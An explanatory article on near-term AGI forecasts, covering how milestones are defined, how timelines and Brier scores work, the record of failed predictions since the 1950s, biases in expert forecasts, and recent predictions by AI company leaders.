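# Forecasts of near-term AGI and who counts as an expert on them

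## What near-term AGI forecasts predict and how they are scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all intellectual work about as well as people. Heads of AI companies, academic researchers, forecasting platforms and independent modellers publish forecasts of when such a system will exist, with dates ranging from next year to the next century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy institute RAND, found that estimates had moved from mid-century towards the near term in about five years. It attributes only part of the remaining disagreement to definitions, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

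### Several milestones under one name

OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). This definition leaves open which work counts and how much of it is "most". Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about human-level AI in two ways. The median answer was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls the gap puzzling, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Respondents may have expected people to keep some jobs, such as priest, or they may not have thought hard about the questions.

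More evidence about what AI can do does not necessarily settle disputes over whether a system has general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a research team that claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of general intelligence in a new model. Critics and supporters largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted as general intelligence.

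In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, showed what a tighter definition of "human-level" AI would involve. Someone interested in jobs might ask when machines can replace workers of median skill in 70% of occupations, after 12 months of training and at the cost of a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might ask when machines can match 90th-percentile workers in only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, regardless of cost. There is no reason to expect both questions to have the same answer.

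Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, however it works. Some forecasters make this measurable by requiring a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A collection of narrow systems could qualify without any of them being AGI, and an AGI with no effect outside the laboratory would not qualify. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when people use it widely and when it visibly alters the economy. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so AI may not take as long. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right.

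The forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) have largely dropped the word AGI from their calculations and work with narrower milestones. Two of these recur in the debates of 2026:

- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR).** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as a choice that an AI company faces. A SAR exists when the company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. It has to write the code and also choose which experiments are worth running. It need not know any law or medicine.
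- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).** This is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 2025 model has a concrete test for it: with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

One person can consistently hold a different date for each milestone. Someone who expects a SAR in 2028, TED-AI in 2030 and transformative AI in 2036 could give any of those years in good faith when asked when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Eli Lifland's median in April 2025 as 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI, by which he meant TED-AI. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought a SAR likely in 2027 but gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The gap between SAR and TED-AI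 depends on how much automated researchers speed up further progress. Simulations with the 2025 model range from a takeoff lasting months to one that fizzles until more computing power arrives.

A milestone's definition can change while its name stays the same. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from April 2025, required a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. By December the same group required only that a SAR match the productivity of a project's best researchers, and had dropped the earlier requirement of 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. An earlier date for the new SAR than for the old one might therefore reflect no change in the group's views.

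The same caution applies to one person's forecasts over time. The AI Futures Project has published a year-by-year list of median forecasts for AGI from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of its forecasters. The entry for November 2020 comes from a remark about the "point of no return", and the one for November 2023 comes from an estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people may be timing when they discuss timelines, including the first appearance of some capability, the moment after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone.

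### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

In AGI forecasting, a "timeline" is a person's probability distribution over the date a stated milestone arrives. Headlines usually reduce this distribution to a single year, which can be done in more than one way.

Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. She spreads the other 47% thinly over later years, with some of it on "never". The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2030, because the probabilities add up to 45% by the end of 2029 and 53% by the end of 2030. Her forecast could be summarized as either "she predicts 2027" or "she expects it around 2030". It also gives an 80% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

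In AGI forecasts, the most likely year (the mode) tends to come before the median because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. When the most likely year is near, AGI can arrive only slightly before it but could arrive fifty years after it.

Confusing forecasters' modes with their medians has already led to misleading news reports. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of superhuman AI, used the year that was then the group's mode; their medians were somewhat later. When the group published a new model, the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the old mode with a date from that model and treated the difference as a change in Kokotajlo's view. But that date came from Lifland's estimates, which the website used by default. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

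A median alone also doesn't show how sure a forecaster is. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave full distributions for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would keep using for coding even if that meant losing all its human software engineers.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
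| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' early dates for an automated coder are within five months of one another, but their late dates are more than forty years apart. All three thought one could plausibly arrive in the first half of 2027. They disagreed far more about how long it might take if it did not come soon. They made their forecasts on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival would not count against them if governments or companies deliberately slowed it down.

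### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events she calls 70% likely should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome of a single event.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and failure to separate likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

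Suppose Ann gives an event a 10% chance, Ben gives it 60%, and it happens. Ann scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, where lower is better. Ben did much better on this question, but one question doesn't show who is the better forecaster. Suppose they make the same forecasts for ten such events, each of which really had a 10% chance, and one happens. Ann scores 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, an average of 0.09. Ben scores 0.16 once and 0.36 nine times, an average of 0.34. Ann is the better forecaster over the ten events, even though Ben scored better on the one that happened.

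If an event has true probability p and a forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for misjudging the probability, and the second is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The penalty is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating more or less confidence than they have. The score works better over many questions because the luck evens out while the penalty remains.

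Under any one definition, AGI can arrive for the first time only once. Forecasters can split a timeline into many questions (will it be here by the end of 2027, of 2028, of 2029?), but a single event settles them all, so they provide much less evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than the same number of independent questions would. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a basic weakness of the field. Today, forecasters can be scored only on nearer and smaller questions, and good calibration on those does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

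A forecast of AGI cannot be scored unless it has a deadline and a definition. "AGI is coming soon" can never be shown to be wrong because it sets no deadline, and someone who forecasts "AGI by 2030" without defining AGI can decide afterwards whether it came true. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. People who had forecast AGI for 2026 could therefore cite these statements as proof, and people who had forecast it for 2040 could dismiss them.

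Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with a very strong tournament record, tied AGI to a particular event. A system must pass a Turing test in which the judges try in earnest to expose the machine, and the human it competes against is in the top 5% of people and can consult experts. Anthropic's forecast is less specific. The company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to turn that description into predictions that events could confirm or refute.

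A precise forecasting question may not be the interesting one. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* records the medians for separate questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which on the same day in October 2022 were 2028 and 2040. The four-part Metaculus definition that 80,000 Hours examined requires general robotic skill, so a system could do most office work without meeting it. The definition does not require the ability to carry out long projects, so a system could also meet it and be unable to do most remote jobs.

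### Competence, track record and perceived authority

People may be called "AGI experts" for quite different reasons. Forecasting AGI well seems to require both knowledge of the technology and good judgement about probabilities, and people with one do not always have the other. 80,000 Hours observes that a researcher can publish AI papers as a specialist in one kind of algorithm without being good at thinking about trends across the field. Superforecasters, people selected for unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, have shown their judgement mostly on short-run political and economic questions, and many know less about AI than AI researchers do.

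Others can judge a forecaster's competence by their track record, which compares past forecasts, including dates and probabilities, with what happened. A short record can mislead. If a hundred people each name a different year for AGI and it arrives in one of those years, one of them will have named the right year, possibly without any skill. Competent newcomers also have no track record yet.

A person has perceived authority when journalists, officials or the public treat them as an expert, whether or not they are competent. A job title, a prize or a widely read essay can confer it long before any of the person's forecasts can be scored. There is little to check this authority against on AGI, because no profession licenses people to forecast it, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it is not even clear what would qualify someone.

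There are four main views on whom to believe.

- **Nobody with a date.** Past predictions have been so poor, and the event is so ill-defined, that no one's date for AGI deserves trust.
- **The people who build AI.** They know the technology best and see new systems before anyone else, so their expectations should carry the most weight.
- **Pooled judgements.** Surveys, tournaments and prediction markets combine many people's estimates, and the errors of individuals partly cancel out.
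- **Those who model trends.** The best guide is a forecast that extends measured quantities, such as computing power or the length of task an AI can complete, under assumptions that others can inspect and change.

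## The case for distrust: failed predictions from the 1950s to 2012

The view that nobody who gives a date for AGI should be believed rests mainly on history. From the 1950s onwards, some of the founders of artificial intelligence predicted in print that machines would match the human mind within a few decades. Those deadlines passed, as have many set by later researchers and futurists. Sceptics can argue from this record without knowing anything about current AI. The people who were wrong in the 1950s and 1960s understood computers as well as anyone alive, and they had just watched machines do things no machine had done before. Sceptics argue that people who announce dates today have similar standing and evidence, so their predictions should be doubted as much as the old ones unless they can show what has changed.

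The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists dated forecasts and marks each one as open or falsified. Its entries extend well past 2012 and include failed forecasts by researchers and executives about radiology, self-driving cars and many other subjects. Some of the older forecasts read differently in the original texts, which affects how much the record proves.

### What the pioneers predicted

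Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky helped found AI as a field, and Hans Moravec was a pioneer of robotics. I. J. Good was a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and Ray Kurzweil was an inventor and futurist.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
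| Simon | 1960 | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| Good | 1962 | A machine will set off an explosive development of science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Missed |
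| Vinge | 1993 | Technology will create greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | Deadline not reached |
| Kurzweil | By 2012 | A computer will pass the Turing test | 2029 | Deadline not reached |

In a talk published in 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would win at chess, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of the talk, including Simon's concession that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few". The chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten. In a 1998 email to William Rapaport, a computer scientist who had asked for the reference, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise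 in futurology" and said he would make them again. Deep Blue had won the year before, so he may have been counting which predictions came true and ignoring when.

Simon's most famous forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". The Archive dates it to 1965. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, quotes it from a 1960 source, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expects people to go on operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. That defence is only partly convincing, because Simon thought people would keep those jobs through comparative advantage. They would do the work at which machines had the smallest edge over them, which could happen even if machines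 could do everything.

Good changed his predicted date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he had moved to 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 date. His best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" and gives only better-than-even odds of one by 2000. The Archive marks this as falsified, but one non-event does not refute a forecast of, say, 55%. That forecast would get a Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have earned by saying 50%.

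Good predicted the technology much better than the date, so knowing how a machine will work evidently does not tell a forecaster when it will arrive. He expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and to handle ordinary language with great ease. That is a fair description of the leading systems of 2026.

The most striking early forecast may not be genuine. In 1970 Brad Darrach, a journalist at *Life* magazine, reported Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined the robot exploring the moon for months when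 it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent time with Darrach also complained of imaginary quotations. The Archive still lists the remark among Minsky's failures. Nobody disputes that Minsky made his 1967 forecast, and that one is enough to count against him.

Moravec extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match the brain's. The Archive judges that the hardware arrived roughly as he expected but the abilities did not. Vinge relied on the same hardware trend. The Archive marks him as wrong as of 2023, because he wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". But the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates to avoid hiding behind a relative one. He said he would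 be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range with four years left.

Kurzweil's record is harder to judge. The Archive quotes a 1999 book in which computers routinely pass the Turing test by 2019, which did not happen. Yet Kurzweil has also given 2029 as the date for a computer to pass, calling this one of his "key (and consistent) predictions", and he has a bet on that date with Mitchell Kapor. According to the encyclopedia entry *Technological singularity*, he also expects a "singularity", a point beyond which superhuman machines make the future unpredictable, in about 2045.

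Lists of failed dates leave out predictions that were too pessimistic. In the early days of computing, many people said that AI was impossible. Stuart Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012) points out that such claims name no year and so never appear on a graph of missed deadlines. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate between languages because translation takes intuition. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, often wrote that some task was impossible for a "digital computer" when his arguments applied only to the programming methods of the 1960s. Pessimists who named dates could also be wrong. A reader who commented on Armstrong's post expected computers to master the board game Go by about 2030, but a computer beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

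### How widespread the early optimism was

The sceptic's argument is strongest if the whole field shared the pioneers' confidence. Muehlhauser found that enthusiasm for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 but never won everyone over. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce, who had opened his lecture by admitting that he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered some bets on what machines would eventually do, Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?"

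Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was as eminent as any of the optimists and had attended the 1956 conference that launched AI. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. One of the better judges of the 1960s was a self-declared outsider and another, Shannon, was a leading insider, so expertise in computing did not distinguish those who got the timing badly wrong from those who did not.

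In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared these answers with ten surveys made since 2005 and found that Michie's median of 50 years was the third most distant of the eleven. The comparison is rough, because Michie seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50 years. Although these ordinary researchers were much less wrong than Simon, a sceptic can point out that more than half of them were still too early, since by most definitions no such machine existed in 1992 or in 2022.

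According to Muehlhauser, most researchers had become cautious about predicting human-level AI by the mid-1970s. The commercial boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned colleagues against overclaiming. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 public forecasts, and only three date from 1971 to 1992. Five come from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and another 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collection therefore doesn't amount to 65 independent failures or near-failures, because many of the forecasts come from the same few social circles.

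Muehlhauser also tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. With fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he thought he might well have come to share their optimism. With more than 40 hours, his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read Dreyfus's 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He judged its criticisms of the period's methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He admits that nobody can fully rule out hindsight in such an exercise. If he is right, a careful reader could have found the weaknesses in the arguments for the early forecasts years before the deadlines passed. That favours examining the reasoning behind each new forecast over discounting them all equally.

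### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Individual anecdotes can't show whether bad forecasting was typical. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to measure this in *How We're Predicting AI*. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), had searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. *AI timeline prediction data* records that Muehlhauser and the institute commissioned and paid for the search.

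Very few of the 95 forecasts took the form "a 50% chance by 2040", so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% probability, or, for a group of experts, the median member's year. When a forecast concerned something slightly below or above human level, he used its date unchanged. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to decide whether the speaker meant a range or an end date, and the choice could move the entry by fifteen years.

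Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at them. Psychologists have found that expert judgement works best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, where a problem can be broken into parts and experts agree on what they are looking at. Forecasting the first human-level AI has almost none of these features. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", progress that follows from enough money and labour, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved, and that the age of the hypothesis suggested a solution was not close. They complained that many forecasters assumed AI was all grind and would appear once computers were fast enough.

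The data seemed to bear out Armstrong and Sotala's expectations. Forecasts made at about the same time often differed by fifty years, so most of them had to be badly wrong whatever happened. Expert predictions also clustered, with 21 of 62 (34%) putting AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check the prediction. Among non-experts, 13 of 33 predictions (39%) fell in the same range, and the two graphs looked almost identical. A graph of the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no visible difference on this question, and that recent forecasts probably shared the errors of the old ones.

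Two analyses found little support for the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people predict marvellous technologies just in time to save their own lives. The idea goes back to Pattie Maes of MIT, who reportedly found that public predictions of uploading minds into computers matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy, but nobody kept her data. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions in their dataset, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law held, older people would also forecast shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted wait in an edited version of the data. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that the law might still hold for uploading, which would rescue a dying person more directly than human-level AI would.

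### The misread column

The finding that experts did no better than amateurs, which gave sceptics their most quotable evidence, came from a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public spreadsheet of predictions had no column recording who was an expert. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the label "expert authority" had probably been misread as marking predictions by experts. The label described how a prediction had been reached, and covered both experts' unexplained intuitions and non-experts' appeals to experts. Exactly 62 entries had this label, the same as the supposed number of experts.

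The two groups therefore did not cleanly separate experts from non-experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both. Marcus Hutter, a prominent AI theorist, was classed as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was classed as an expert.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasts again by the forecasters' occupation, separating those who worked specifically on general intelligence from other AI researchers.

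| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts no longer look alike. AGI researchers and futurists expected AI much sooner than everyone else did, and all the groups except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. The exact percentages mean little because the samples are small (futurists and "others" made only six statements each after 2000).

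Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion, arguing that experts still contradicted one another, many of their forecasts had failed, and psychological research suggested that skill at this task would be hard to acquire. He is right that these points survive. They show that individual forecasts are unreliable, but they don't support the more damaging claim that experts know no more than anyone else.

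### Who forecasts, and which forecasts reach the public

In the edited data, the median forecast from AGI researchers since 2000 was 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers might expect human-level AI sooner because they know more about it, or they might have entered the field because they already expected it soon. Someone who thinks it is two centuries away has less reason to spend a career on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* takes the second explanation seriously but can't rule out the first. The 18-year gap is a rough upper limit on how much self-selection shifts AGI researchers' forecasts relative to those of other AI researchers. AI researchers as a whole may also predict dates that are too early, by a less certain amount.

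A second bias comes from what people choose to say in public. Someone who expects AI in ten years has an urgent reason to write a book about it, and a publisher has a reason to print it, while someone who expects nothing for a century usually writes about something else. People who compile forecasts can add to this bias. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. The original dataset included Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 but left out Kapor's that none would. To estimate the size of the effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with anonymous surveys of similar people. The surveys' median dates were later, by less than a decade.

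These estimates gave a reader in 2012 who saw an AGI researcher publicly forecast AGI for 2035 reason to move the date later, possibly by two or three decades, but not to ignore the forecast. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concluded that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds, "though still potentially fairly informative". Adding decades to a forecast of next year would make little sense, because AI Impacts measured the biases on people who mostly looked decades ahead, and a forecaster looking one year ahead relies on different evidence.

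### What past misses imply

Armstrong and Sotala's gloomiest inference was that forecasting habits had not changed, because failed forecasts resembled the rest. AI Impacts objected that failed forecasts are not a fair sample of old ones, because short forecasts fail first. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI: one in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine forecasts have failed: three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year and one thirty-year. Short forecasts are overrepresented among the failures even though forecasting habits never changed. Adding a new batch of forecasts in 2010 would make the whole collection match the failures only if the new forecasts were mostly short, for example six of ten years, three of twenty and none of thirty. A close match between failed forecasts and all forecasts would thus suggest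 that people had changed their habits.

Comparing old forecasts with new ones is a better test. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* did this after removing duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person, which cut the 95 entries to 65. All six forecasts from before 1980 predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Forecasts from before and after 2000 looked similar. That similarity gives the sceptic some support, since one might expect forecasters who learn from events to change their estimates.

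Even so, a forecaster can say "about twenty years" for decades without being foolish. Suppose she thinks that AI, if it has not already arrived, has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. Her median is then about 23 years away, and after ten years without AI it is still about 23 years away, because on her view nothing has changed the yearly chance. If she is unsure of that chance, she should lower it as years pass without AI. The number of failed forecasts is much weaker evidence than the passage of time, because AI's failure to arrive by 1980 is the same single fact whether one person or a thousand had predicted that date.

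Also, until AGI exists, a list of failed forecasts can include only those that predicted it too early. A 1990 forecast that AGI would take until 2150 may turn out to be wrong by a century, but nobody could list it as a mistake today. Before an event happens for the first time, every forecast that has come due has failed, so an unbroken run of failures doesn't show whether AGI is one year away or two hundred.

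Many forecasts of smaller milestones can already be checked, and they show errors in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked milestones from a 2016 survey of AI researchers and found that six had come earlier than the experts expected and six later. However, *2025 in ai predictions* found that forecasts for 2025 were mostly too optimistic about progress.

The record justifies wide uncertainty. Armstrong and Sotala called for dramatically more uncertainty about any predicted AI date, for reasons that did not depend on the misread column. But wider uncertainty means allowing for both earlier and later dates. It moves some of the probability in a confident forecast of 2030 to later decades, and some of the probability in a confident forecast of 2100 to earlier ones. A sceptic who responds to a forecast of 2030 with "not in my lifetime" is also making a timeline forecast,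 with no better feedback to base it on than Simon had in 1957.

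## The case for trusting the people who build AI

When Simon forecast thinking machines in 1957, he had a few small programs and no measured trend leading from them to general intelligence. People who work at AI companies can argue that they are in a much better position. They use models that nobody outside has seen, and they know what their company is training next. Many of them have also watched AI improve year after year with more computing power, while outsiders repeatedly predicted that progress would soon stop.

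### What insiders can see

Companies often finish models long before they release them. OpenAI completed GPT-4's training in August 2022, and the public first used it in March 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its latest model, Mythos, because people could use it to get past cybersecurity protections across the internet. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), the company did not announce until June that some customers had an equally powerful model. Between April and June, most other people had to guess what Anthropic's staff knew about the best AI's abilities.

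Knowing which methods a company is trying can matter even more. In 2024 many commentators thought progress was stalling, because training ever-larger language models seemed to bring smaller gains. Meanwhile, OpenAI was teaching models to reason. Its engineers gave a model problems with checkable answers, had it write out a chain of reasoning, and adjusted it to produce more chains like those that ended in the right answer. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3, its second reasoning model, had solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Its predecessor had solved almost none of them. The *Wall Street Journal* ran a story about delays to GPT-5 the same day. A few weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. He had been watching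 the new method work for months, though newspaper readers could easily have taken his claim for bluster.

Insiders also have long experience with scaling laws, the regular relationship between the computing power used to train a model and its performance. GPT-4 surprised the public much more than it surprised people who had followed this work. But researchers had published papers on scaling laws by 2020, so the insiders' advantage in this case came from taking public graphs seriously, which outsiders could also have done.

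Only the companies know in detail how much AI is helping their own researchers, and this knowledge helps in forecasting how soon AI could do the research alone. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The AI Futures Project, an outside group, estimates that AI has roughly doubled coders' productivity at AI companies. Anthropic's staff may know something the outside modellers don't, or they may overestimate how much AI is helping them.

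Insiders have also been too pessimistic about AI progress, so anyone who decides to trust them still has to choose which ones. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said no model could learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, not even a "GPT-5000". Within months GPT-3.5 could answer such questions some of the time, and GPT-4 later answered them easily. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, dismissed AI agents (systems that carry out long chains of tasks) as slop and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he tried some newer ones and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

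### What Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have predicted

The heads of three leading companies have each made several forecasts since 2024: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

| Speaker | When | Forecast | Date this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | The 2030s |
| Altman | January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce | 2025 |
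| Altman | June 2025 | AI will "likely" produce novel insights; robots "may" do real-world tasks | 2026; 2027 |
| Altman | July 2026 | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | Already here |
| Altman | December 2026 | Humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" | None given |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", or much later | 2026 at the earliest |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI will beat almost all humans at almost all tasks in 2–3 years | 2027 to early 2028 |
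| Amodei | January 2026 | AI will be better at "essentially everything" within a few years, if the trend continues | Around the end of the 2020s |
| Hassabis | Autumn 2024 | AGI could come in "as soon as 10 years" | 2034 at the earliest |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | AGI is probably 3–5 years away | 2028 to early 2030 |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | AGI will come around 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
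| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI is 2–3 years away | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Altman's statements have become harder to check over time. In September 2024, he said AI far beyond human ability could be "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Three thousand days from then would end in late 2032, and five thousand in 2038. Nine months later, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that "the takeoff has started". By July 2026 he thought the singularity had arrived, but in December he put it in the future again (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He may be using the word loosely, but then nobody can check either remark as a forecast.

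Of the three, Amodei took the greatest risk of being proved wrong with his January 2025 forecast, because its window closes in January 2028. Two months later, Anthropic officially forecast an even earlier date, late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei's January 2026 forecast is safer because it depends on an exponential trend continuing, and its "a few years" could extend well past January 2028.

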